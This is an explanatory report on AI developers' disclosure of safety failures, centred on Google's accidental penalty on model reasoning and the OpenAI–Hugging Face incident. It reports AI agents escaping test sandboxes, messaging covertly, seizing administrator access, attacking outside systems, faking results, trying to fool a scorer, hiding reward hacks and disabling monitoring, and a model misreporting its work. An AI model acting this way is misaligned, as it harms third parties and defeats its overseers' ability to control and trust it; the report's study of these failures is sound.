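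Where a bad result appears in the document also matters, since few people read a hundred pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts several in its opening overview. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews most major system cards, discusses them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, and OpenAI had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of OpenAI, praised the company for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly and for admitting that the model had crossed its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

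### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can most easily check claims about released models, because they can run their own tests on them. They sometimes find things the developer did not report because nobody had yet thought of the test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, pointed out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning showed, which matters because developers read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist. Even a card that was complete when published can miss something important, so developers have good reason to add to old cards.

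Outsiders are much less able to check claims about training, a model in internal use, or a version the company never released, because the company holds the logs. An outside tester with early access can confirm some of the results, but normally works on terms agreed with the developer and sees only what the developer provides. Governments are not yet well placed to help. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they graded had reasonable institutions for overseeing AI but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying companies' claims.

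An accurately reported test result can also mislead readers about how a model behaves in use. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, its score will be too favourable. For this reason, Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, and he sees GPT-6.2 scoring similarly to its predecessor on most alignment tests as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be too pessimistic, but readers cannot rule out his interpretation from the scores alone.

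Readers can at least check whether a company's figures are consistent with one another. Google's account of a training mistake shows how much they can learn this way.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The safety report gives the details in a short passage, which Cheng quoted on LessWrong.

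Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes it. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and a developer can discourage it by having the grader deduct points for it.

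Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the grader can see that reasoning, a model that takes a shortcut is more likely to lose points if it mentions the shortcut there. Training therefore rewards the model for either no longer taking shortcuts or no longer writing about them, and the second is often easier to learn.

Google looked back at a small run in which this had happened, and which was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

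- words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning;
- features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable Google run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

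The 61 per cent fall is in the model's vocabulary, and a rough calculation suggests that the number of shortcuts it discussed openly fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training, mentioning 89 and keeping quiet about 11. If the 26 per cent rise in hacking features means 26 per cent more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80 and kept quiet about 46. The number it discussed openly would then have fallen by about 10 per cent, while the number it kept quiet about would have roughly quadrupled.

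The model may have used fewer telltale words about each shortcut, or the measures may count different things. A reader can't tell which from the relative changes alone and would need the number of shortcuts at each stage. Either way, a monitor that searched the reasoning for such words would have shown a large improvement while the hacking was apparently getting worse.

### Why the account is useful

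Because Google's account identifies a cause, engineers at other developers can check whether any of their own graders see a model's reasoning, which may take an afternoon. A report that a model had "become less transparent during training" would have been just as true, but those engineers wouldn't have known what to check.

The measurements support the explanation. If Google had counted only words about hacking, it could have reported the accident as a success. But it also examined the solutions, which showed that the hacking had continued. The comparison run makes it much less likely that models simply write less about hacking as training goes on. However, this compares only two small runs, which may have differed in other ways.

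Dragan and Popa cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI supported this conclusion in March 2025, when they reported that a model they had deliberately penalised for bad thoughts kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions. Google's result is valuable partly because it shows that a company can penalise a model's reasoning by mistake, and may not notice if it looks only at what the model writes.

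The disclosure probably did Google little harm, because the accident hurt nobody and did not affect a product, and the lesson supports a policy the company already had. The account is a good example of how to write up a bad result, but weak evidence that Google would be as candid about an embarrassing one. It matters more to users whether the same fault affected the training of a model they rely on, and they cannot learn that using figures from a small experimental run.

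### A late card: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was slower with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public on 25 March 2025 as "experimental" and without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about its risk assessments and their results.

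A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing". The company said a report was on its way and, separately, that it had not published a card because the release was experimental. This reason is not very convincing, because people could use the model whatever Google called it, and a company that waits until the experimental stage ends to publish a card could delay its safety evidence by prolonging that stage.

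Google published a model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. An expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 12 weeks after the release. It reports that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google had run tests before the release, so people using the model in April had good reason to want the results then.

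Other companies were no more forthcoming that spring. Fortune found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as Google's first one. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. A developer can easily skip a report if it decides for itself which models need one.

### Two events that became public through the press

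Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The company told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

According to the Times, executives decided not to announce the intrusion because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner information. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security. After the story appeared, OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and told its board at the time.

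These reasons are sensible if only OpenAI's customers had an interest in the intrusion, but other laboratories had similar forums and might have wanted a warning, and outsiders could not check the company's judgment of who the hacker was. The documents that AI companies publish have no obvious place for such events. A system card, for example, describes a model, whereas the intrusion concerned the company's own security. SB 53 would not have required a report either, since nobody was hurt.

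The second event began in late 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Times he had heard that the test used an early version of GPT-4 and had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

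Microsoft later confirmed Kokotajlo's claim. It said that small tests of Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. OpenAI published GPT-4's system card in March 2023, months after some people in India began receiving answers from an early version of the model.

Shaw may well have believed the denial. The tests were small and had taken place about 18 months earlier, and a spokesman depends on what colleagues remember. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's own directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. If the two companies had kept a dated list of which models they tested on the public and who approved each test, Microsoft could have checked it before answering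 the Times.

OpenAI kept quiet about the intrusion and did not dispute it once the Times had the story, whereas Microsoft made a false statement that it then had to withdraw. The false statement is probably worse for an organisation's credibility, because readers will remember it the next time a spokesperson denies something. OpenAI's silence did more harm to the public record, because nobody outside the company could learn from the intrusion for over a year.

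### A cancelled model: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release over safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) drew partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, so the company helped shape the first account. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

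Jain said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also tended to continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models instead.

This was a responsible decision, and Jain explained the reasons clearly, but did not say how often the model had deceived users, in which tests, or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. Without rates, the press was free to dramatize the story. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) appeared the next morning. Its headline makes the model sound far more sinister than Zeff's earlier description of a model that "wasn't always honest".

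Developers write system cards for models they release, so a cancelled model usually has none. The worst test results may therefore be the least likely to appear in a public document, because a company won't release a model it finds too unsafe to sell. California's release-day summaries also don't cover cancelled models, and the summaries on internal use are confidential.

The lack of published results for GPT-6.1 Astra also makes the next model harder to judge. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card's overview shows that the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one kind of honesty, reporting known obstacles. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Without figures for both models, readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was much better than the cancelled model in this respect or only slightly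 better. A page or two of results for GPT-6.1 Astra would have shown how well a model must do for OpenAI to release it.

### How complete the documents are

The best-known attempt to score how much AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Each company is scored on 100 questions and gets one point for each adequate answer. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the Stanford researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

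Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index, gives Google a point for naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how website owners can opt out. This information is useful to website owners, but it does not show whether Google publishes its bad test results. A company could score well on the index while leaving out its most worrying finding, because the scorers cannot deduct points for a test they do not know about.

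*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used AI agents and found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. For most of these agents, then, the main problem was that the developer had published no such results at all. Some of the agents run on models that have their own system cards, but an agent can also send emails, run code and spend money, so tests of the model alone may miss what can go wrong.

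### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Officials can also use American consumer law to see what companies leave out of their safety documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

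The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not need a new AI law or a definition of "incident". A system card is partly a statement to customers about a product. If the card describes a model as staying within its limits while the company's internal records show repeated failures, the agency could argue that the card misled customers. The investigation compares the company's public documents with its private ones, which no outside reader can do.

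Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The investigation may also affect what companies write in their cards. Lawyers who expect the FTC to read every card will want to remove claims the company cannot support, which would improve the cards, but they may also want to remove voluntary details such as Google's account of its training accident. The FTC could reduce that risk by making clear that it is looking for misleading claims and will not treat a company's candid account of a failure as evidence against that company.

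### A checklist for judging an entry

In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers. The questions below are simpler and apply to any entry about a bad result.

- *Did it happen in use, or did testers stage it?* A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog about tests in the summer of 2026 keeps the two apart. It describes simulations with models from six developers, in which researchers actively looked for misbehaviour "under controlled conditions". Separately, it mentions a real case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.
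- *Which version of the model was it?* The entry should state whether people can use that version and which safeguards were switched on. Google made clear that its accident happened in a small run outside production.
- *How many runs were there?* If a behaviour never appears in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of runs). At a million uses a day, that would be 30,000 cases.
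- *How often did it happen?* A rate needs a numerator and a denominator. "Rare" is too vague to compare with the next model's result, and "up 26 per cent" means little without the starting point.
- *How bad could it have been?* A model that deletes an invented file may have had no access to real ones, or may have been one wrong setting away from them. The entry should explain what stopped the damage.
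- *What caused it, and how does the developer know?* A comparison run is much better evidence than a plausible story. If the cause is a guess, the entry should label it as one.
- *What did the developer change, and did it repeat the test?* OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports both a loss of jailbreak resistance and an adjustment in response, which Mowshowitz judged a partial remedy. The result from before the fix should stay in the document, since other developers may have the same fault and not the fix.
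- *What is missing, and why?* A developer may have good reason to leave out the exact prompts that produced dangerous instructions. If it states that it has done so, a regulator or a trusted researcher knows what to ask for.

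## Giving a first account and revising it: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has an unusually full public record, with accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the state of California and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The public account of what happened changed considerably over four months. OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The models ran as a large number of agents, each in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems.

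### The accounts in order

| Date | Event | Known or claimed at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice of the break-in | AI agents had reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face did not know who ran them, or on which model | The public learns of the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data | Nothing in public |
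| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems | OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI starts the investigation that finds the link a day later |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The models, including a "pre-release" one, had been after test solutions | The attacker has a name |
| 27–29 July (sources differ) | Hugging Face publishes a technical account | Agents had taken about 17,600 recorded actions | Later edits correct the duration, the description of some customer data and the role of outsiders |
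| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds updates to its post | The "pre-release" model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents had also used four accounts on other services | The incident reaches beyond Hugging Face, and OpenAI promises an outside assessment |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May and had taken over part of OpenAI's own research systems | The story now starts two months earlier |
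| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before it began | The number of agents, their motive, and how much OpenAI had known |
| Early October | OpenAI reports a further problem | Agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The trouble is no longer confined to tests |
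| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents and the public of 27 | A court may decide whether OpenAI misled people |

Two of the dates are uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of the Black Hat talk, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, but OpenAI's written report gives 17 July and is probably more reliable. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates Hugging Face's technical account to 27 July, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 29 July. The later date seems unlikely, because *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked to the newly released account on 28 July.

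### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days after it cut the agents off. The notice described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish, and listed what the company had not yet established, including whether the agents had reached customers' data. Hugging Face did not know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without restrictions. Neither was the case, since a developer was testing its own models with the safeguards turned down.

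The notice was useful to others even though it did not identify a culprit. Hugging Face explained that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It advised other companies to set up a capable model they could run themselves before they needed one. Its early count of more than 17,000 recorded events was also consistent with the later technical account, in which the daily totals add up to 17,613.

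OpenAI first thought it might be a victim. According to its technical report of 26 August, it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. While investigating this on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in at Hugging Face. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. Both companies had kept their files, so they could match them within a day.

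OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, before Hugging Face or the press had named it, and called its findings preliminary. Experiments on self-disclosure suggest that coming forward first earns some credit. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that day that the model had been unknown until OpenAI identified it as GPT-5.6 Sol, together with "an even more capable pre-release model".

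The announcement's claim that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" was more flattering than the full story. It was true of the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems. But the announcement gave no indication that OpenAI had spent several days unaware that its agents were the attackers, or that it made the connection only when Hugging Face recognised the credentials.

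Others in the industry soon asked OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. A day later Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI published its first substantial update on 28 July.

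### Revisions that followed new evidence

Hugging Face's corrections were modest and quick. According to Dubach, the company first clarified how long the incident had lasted. The whole recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. A security team needs to know which figure applies before it decides how many days of logs to search. California's complaint, filed in November, uses the clarified figure of two and a half days for the intrusion.

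On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the outside online system that the agents had used as a staging post. An unknown third party had set up the system, and the company made clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in it. Hugging Face had also linked five customer datasets that the agents had reached to the test's answers more firmly than it could support, and in the same edit it described the connection only as apparent. Dubach sensibly argues that these changes were not a failure of reporting, though making them silently would have been.

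The number of agents changed most between the first account and the revised one. OpenAI's July announcement gave no count and referred variously to "an AI agent", "the model" and "our models", so readers could easily picture one agent or a handful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators needed weeks to produce an exact count because they had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI could probably have said much sooner that there were a great many, since in the first hours of 20 July its staff had disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using to communicate.

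The agents' motive also turned out to differ from OpenAI's first account, which described them as going to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR and Redwood found that within hours of finding one another, several days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They therefore spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

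This revision matters to other developers because an engineer who read only the first account might have concluded that the remedy was to keep answer keys out of reach. The later account points to a problem with the tasks themselves. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR and Redwood found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They also found faked output in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, always as small and obvious tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, which somewhat weakens the argument that California's deception clause made the incident reportable.

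### Facts that OpenAI could have given earlier

On 28 July, OpenAI corrected its description of the model that did most of the damage. It had first called this a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. The model was an internal prototype, trained to be highly persistent, that a small number of staff used for research. OpenAI must have known this a week earlier, so the first wording was careless. The company corrected it well, though, by putting the dated update above the original text, which it left unchanged.

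The more serious omissions concern what staff had seen before the attack. OpenAI's August report gives three occasions:

- By 26 May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were passing messages through a shared software service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
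- On 5 July, after the same service had broken down under the load, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. The agents found a new way to communicate a day later.

None of this was in the 21 July announcement, which described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI first spoke publicly about the message board and the July breakdown at Black Hat, 15 days after the announcement. The 27 June decision does not appear in Willison's timeline of that talk, and seems to have become public only with the report three weeks later. In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

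The July announcement may have been written without full knowledge of this. According to OpenAI's report, staff had seen the problem, but the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. By 21 July, however, the company had shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its systems, so the team handling the incident knew that both existed.

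OpenAI said in July that agents had moved around its "research testing environment", but it did not say how far they had got. On 19 July, agents took full control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research infrastructure and gained access to systems that hold passwords and keys. Yet in its 28 July update, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified any other activity as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. The sentence appeared among points about outside services, and OpenAI may have meant only those. A reader would have taken it more broadly and been surprised by the Black Hat talk eight days later.

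The update's second reassurance, that no model planned for release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, was also narrow. Nothing published since contradicts it. But in its August report, OpenAI added that agents running on a different research model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI says this model is distinct from Astra and had different later training. Customers about to receive Astra might still have wanted to know about the incident in July.

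There were decent reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI was rebuilding the affected systems, and other companies ran the same software, whose maker was still fixing the flaws, so describing the method would have helped attackers. These reasons did not apply to disclosing that agents had been leaving one another messages for two months and that staff had investigated twice. That disclosure would have helped other laboratories, since METR and Redwood mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

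Some evidence remains private. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents and is notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no extracts of code or of the agents' real messages. OpenAI also had its outside lawyers hire the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts. American companies commonly do this, and it can keep the experts' findings confidential in later lawsuits. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

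### What came out in the autumn

At the Assembly hearing in August, OpenAI argued that the incident depended on a rare combination of conditions, including reduced safeguards. Its disclosure in early October made that argument less reassuring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company had found internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were not taking a hacking test. About a month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

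Both disclosures appear in the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without enough safeguards. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The June and July alerts, which the public knows about because OpenAI published them, are likely to be important evidence for that claim.

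According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, or about a third. The total depends on how one counts incidents, and the undisclosed cases may have been minor. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either point without a list, which OpenAI has evidently been able to produce.

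The suit asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted every undisclosed incident as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $265,000. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than a small fine.

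California's complaint quotes OpenAI's own reports of its failures and also argues that OpenAI kept quiet about more than 50 incidents. If the state wins mainly by quoting those reports, the suit could make other companies less candid, as the FTC's investigation could. If it wins because of the undisclosed incidents, other companies will have a good reason to disclose more.

State officials also made an error in describing the incident. A coalition of attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI, and a press release from Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday states that in July the company "released" an experimental model, which then broke into computer networks. OpenAI says it never released the model and had corrected the term "pre-release," but the correction had not reached everyone describing the incident.

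OpenAI has responded that California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made a transparent effort to understand the incident, and pointed to the "detailed technical and independent reports" it had published. METR and Redwood wrote the independent report.

### How the outside investigation worked

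Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's announcement. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence they saw dated from 7 July or later.

The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. METR had proposed similar questions in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

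The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators wrote a first report, raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and returned for two days in early August. They noted in their second report that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days in mid-August. Over the six days they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

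On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first and brought the total to about 1,300. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

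This was a good test, because if OpenAI had withheld many transcripts from that week, some messages would have had no matching transcript. But the test depends on having a complete copy of the message board, and the copy also came from OpenAI. Agents had gained the ability to delete or edit messages before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

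OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR and Redwood disclose all of this, along with their concern that the model could have misled them on purpose.

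They could not run the prototype that had done most of the hacking, so they could not test how it would behave under different conditions. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators put a statement on the first page about what OpenAI had removed. They wrote that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI cut "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

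If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators could still have left this statement out, and readers would have known from its absence that something was missing. Readers can see several smaller cuts in the text. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

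The statement cannot cover evidence the investigators never saw. It also leaves the judgment of what was "important" to people who had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In a footnote, the investigators write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone in response, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

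Few auditors would put such an admission in writing. It makes the report more trustworthy in one respect, since readers know the likely direction of any bias, though not which passages it affected. A note on the main judgment calls would have helped, even without the confidential details.

### Whether the investigation was independent

The harshest criticism came from readers on the forum LessWrong, in comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*. One objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own machines. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people again. In this commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny.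 The commenter praised the investigators' work and objected only to the terms of the investigation.

METR and Redwood think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice supplied more data after complaints that it was incomplete. Before this, outsiders usually had only the company's version. Greenblatt (2026) repeats the praise in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* but also lists the questions the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

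METR and Redwood's report does not read like a whitewash, since it contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the attack and detailed the agents' attempts to tamper with records. The critics' objection to its limited scope is more persuasive. The questions most embarrassing to OpenAI concern its staff and managers, such as why a team that had traced the problem to its source on 27 June let the test continue. The only public account of that decision is OpenAI's own report, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. "Independent" is a fair description of their findings about the agents, but OpenAI should not use the word for anything wider.

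According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. For the worst cases, it wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would go further than METR's own work at OpenAI, where it could not run the main model and its scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

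### What a statutory investigator could do

One LessWrong commenter asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, and suggested that the law should require it once an incident is severe enough. Federal law lets NTSB staff enter the site of an aircraft accident without an invitation, inspect any related records and equipment, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Board decides what to examine and publishes its own finding of the probable cause, and an airline cannot limit the investigation to the week of the crash or edit the Board's conclusions.

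The Board still depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines usually join an investigation as "parties", provide engineers and may propose findings, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR understand the data. Few outsiders understand a new airliner or AI model as well as the company that built it. The difference is that the Board leads the work and makes the final decision about what it publishes.

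It also has a different purpose from a prosecutor's. The Board does not assign legal blame, it can only recommend changes, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so a company has somewhat less to fear from answering frankly. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators who wanted to learn from the incident had no power to compel evidence. California's attorney general could compel it and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, but he was gathering evidence for a possible case against the company. The figure of more than 80 incidents came out of the state's investigation. OpenAI had not published it during the ten weeks of voluntary disclosures before the subpoena.

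An investigator with legal powers would also avoid the dilemma in METR's footnote. The NTSB does not need an invitation from Boeing to investigate a crash, so its staff do not have to soften a report to keep access to the next investigation.

The voluntary investigation was faster. METR and Redwood published four weeks after signing their agreement, whereas the NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to issue a final one. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. A sensible law could let invited researchers publish early findings while a public body with wider powers continues the investigation. It would make most sense for the law to start with incidents that harm people outside the company, because those people have the strongest claim to an account that the company does not control.

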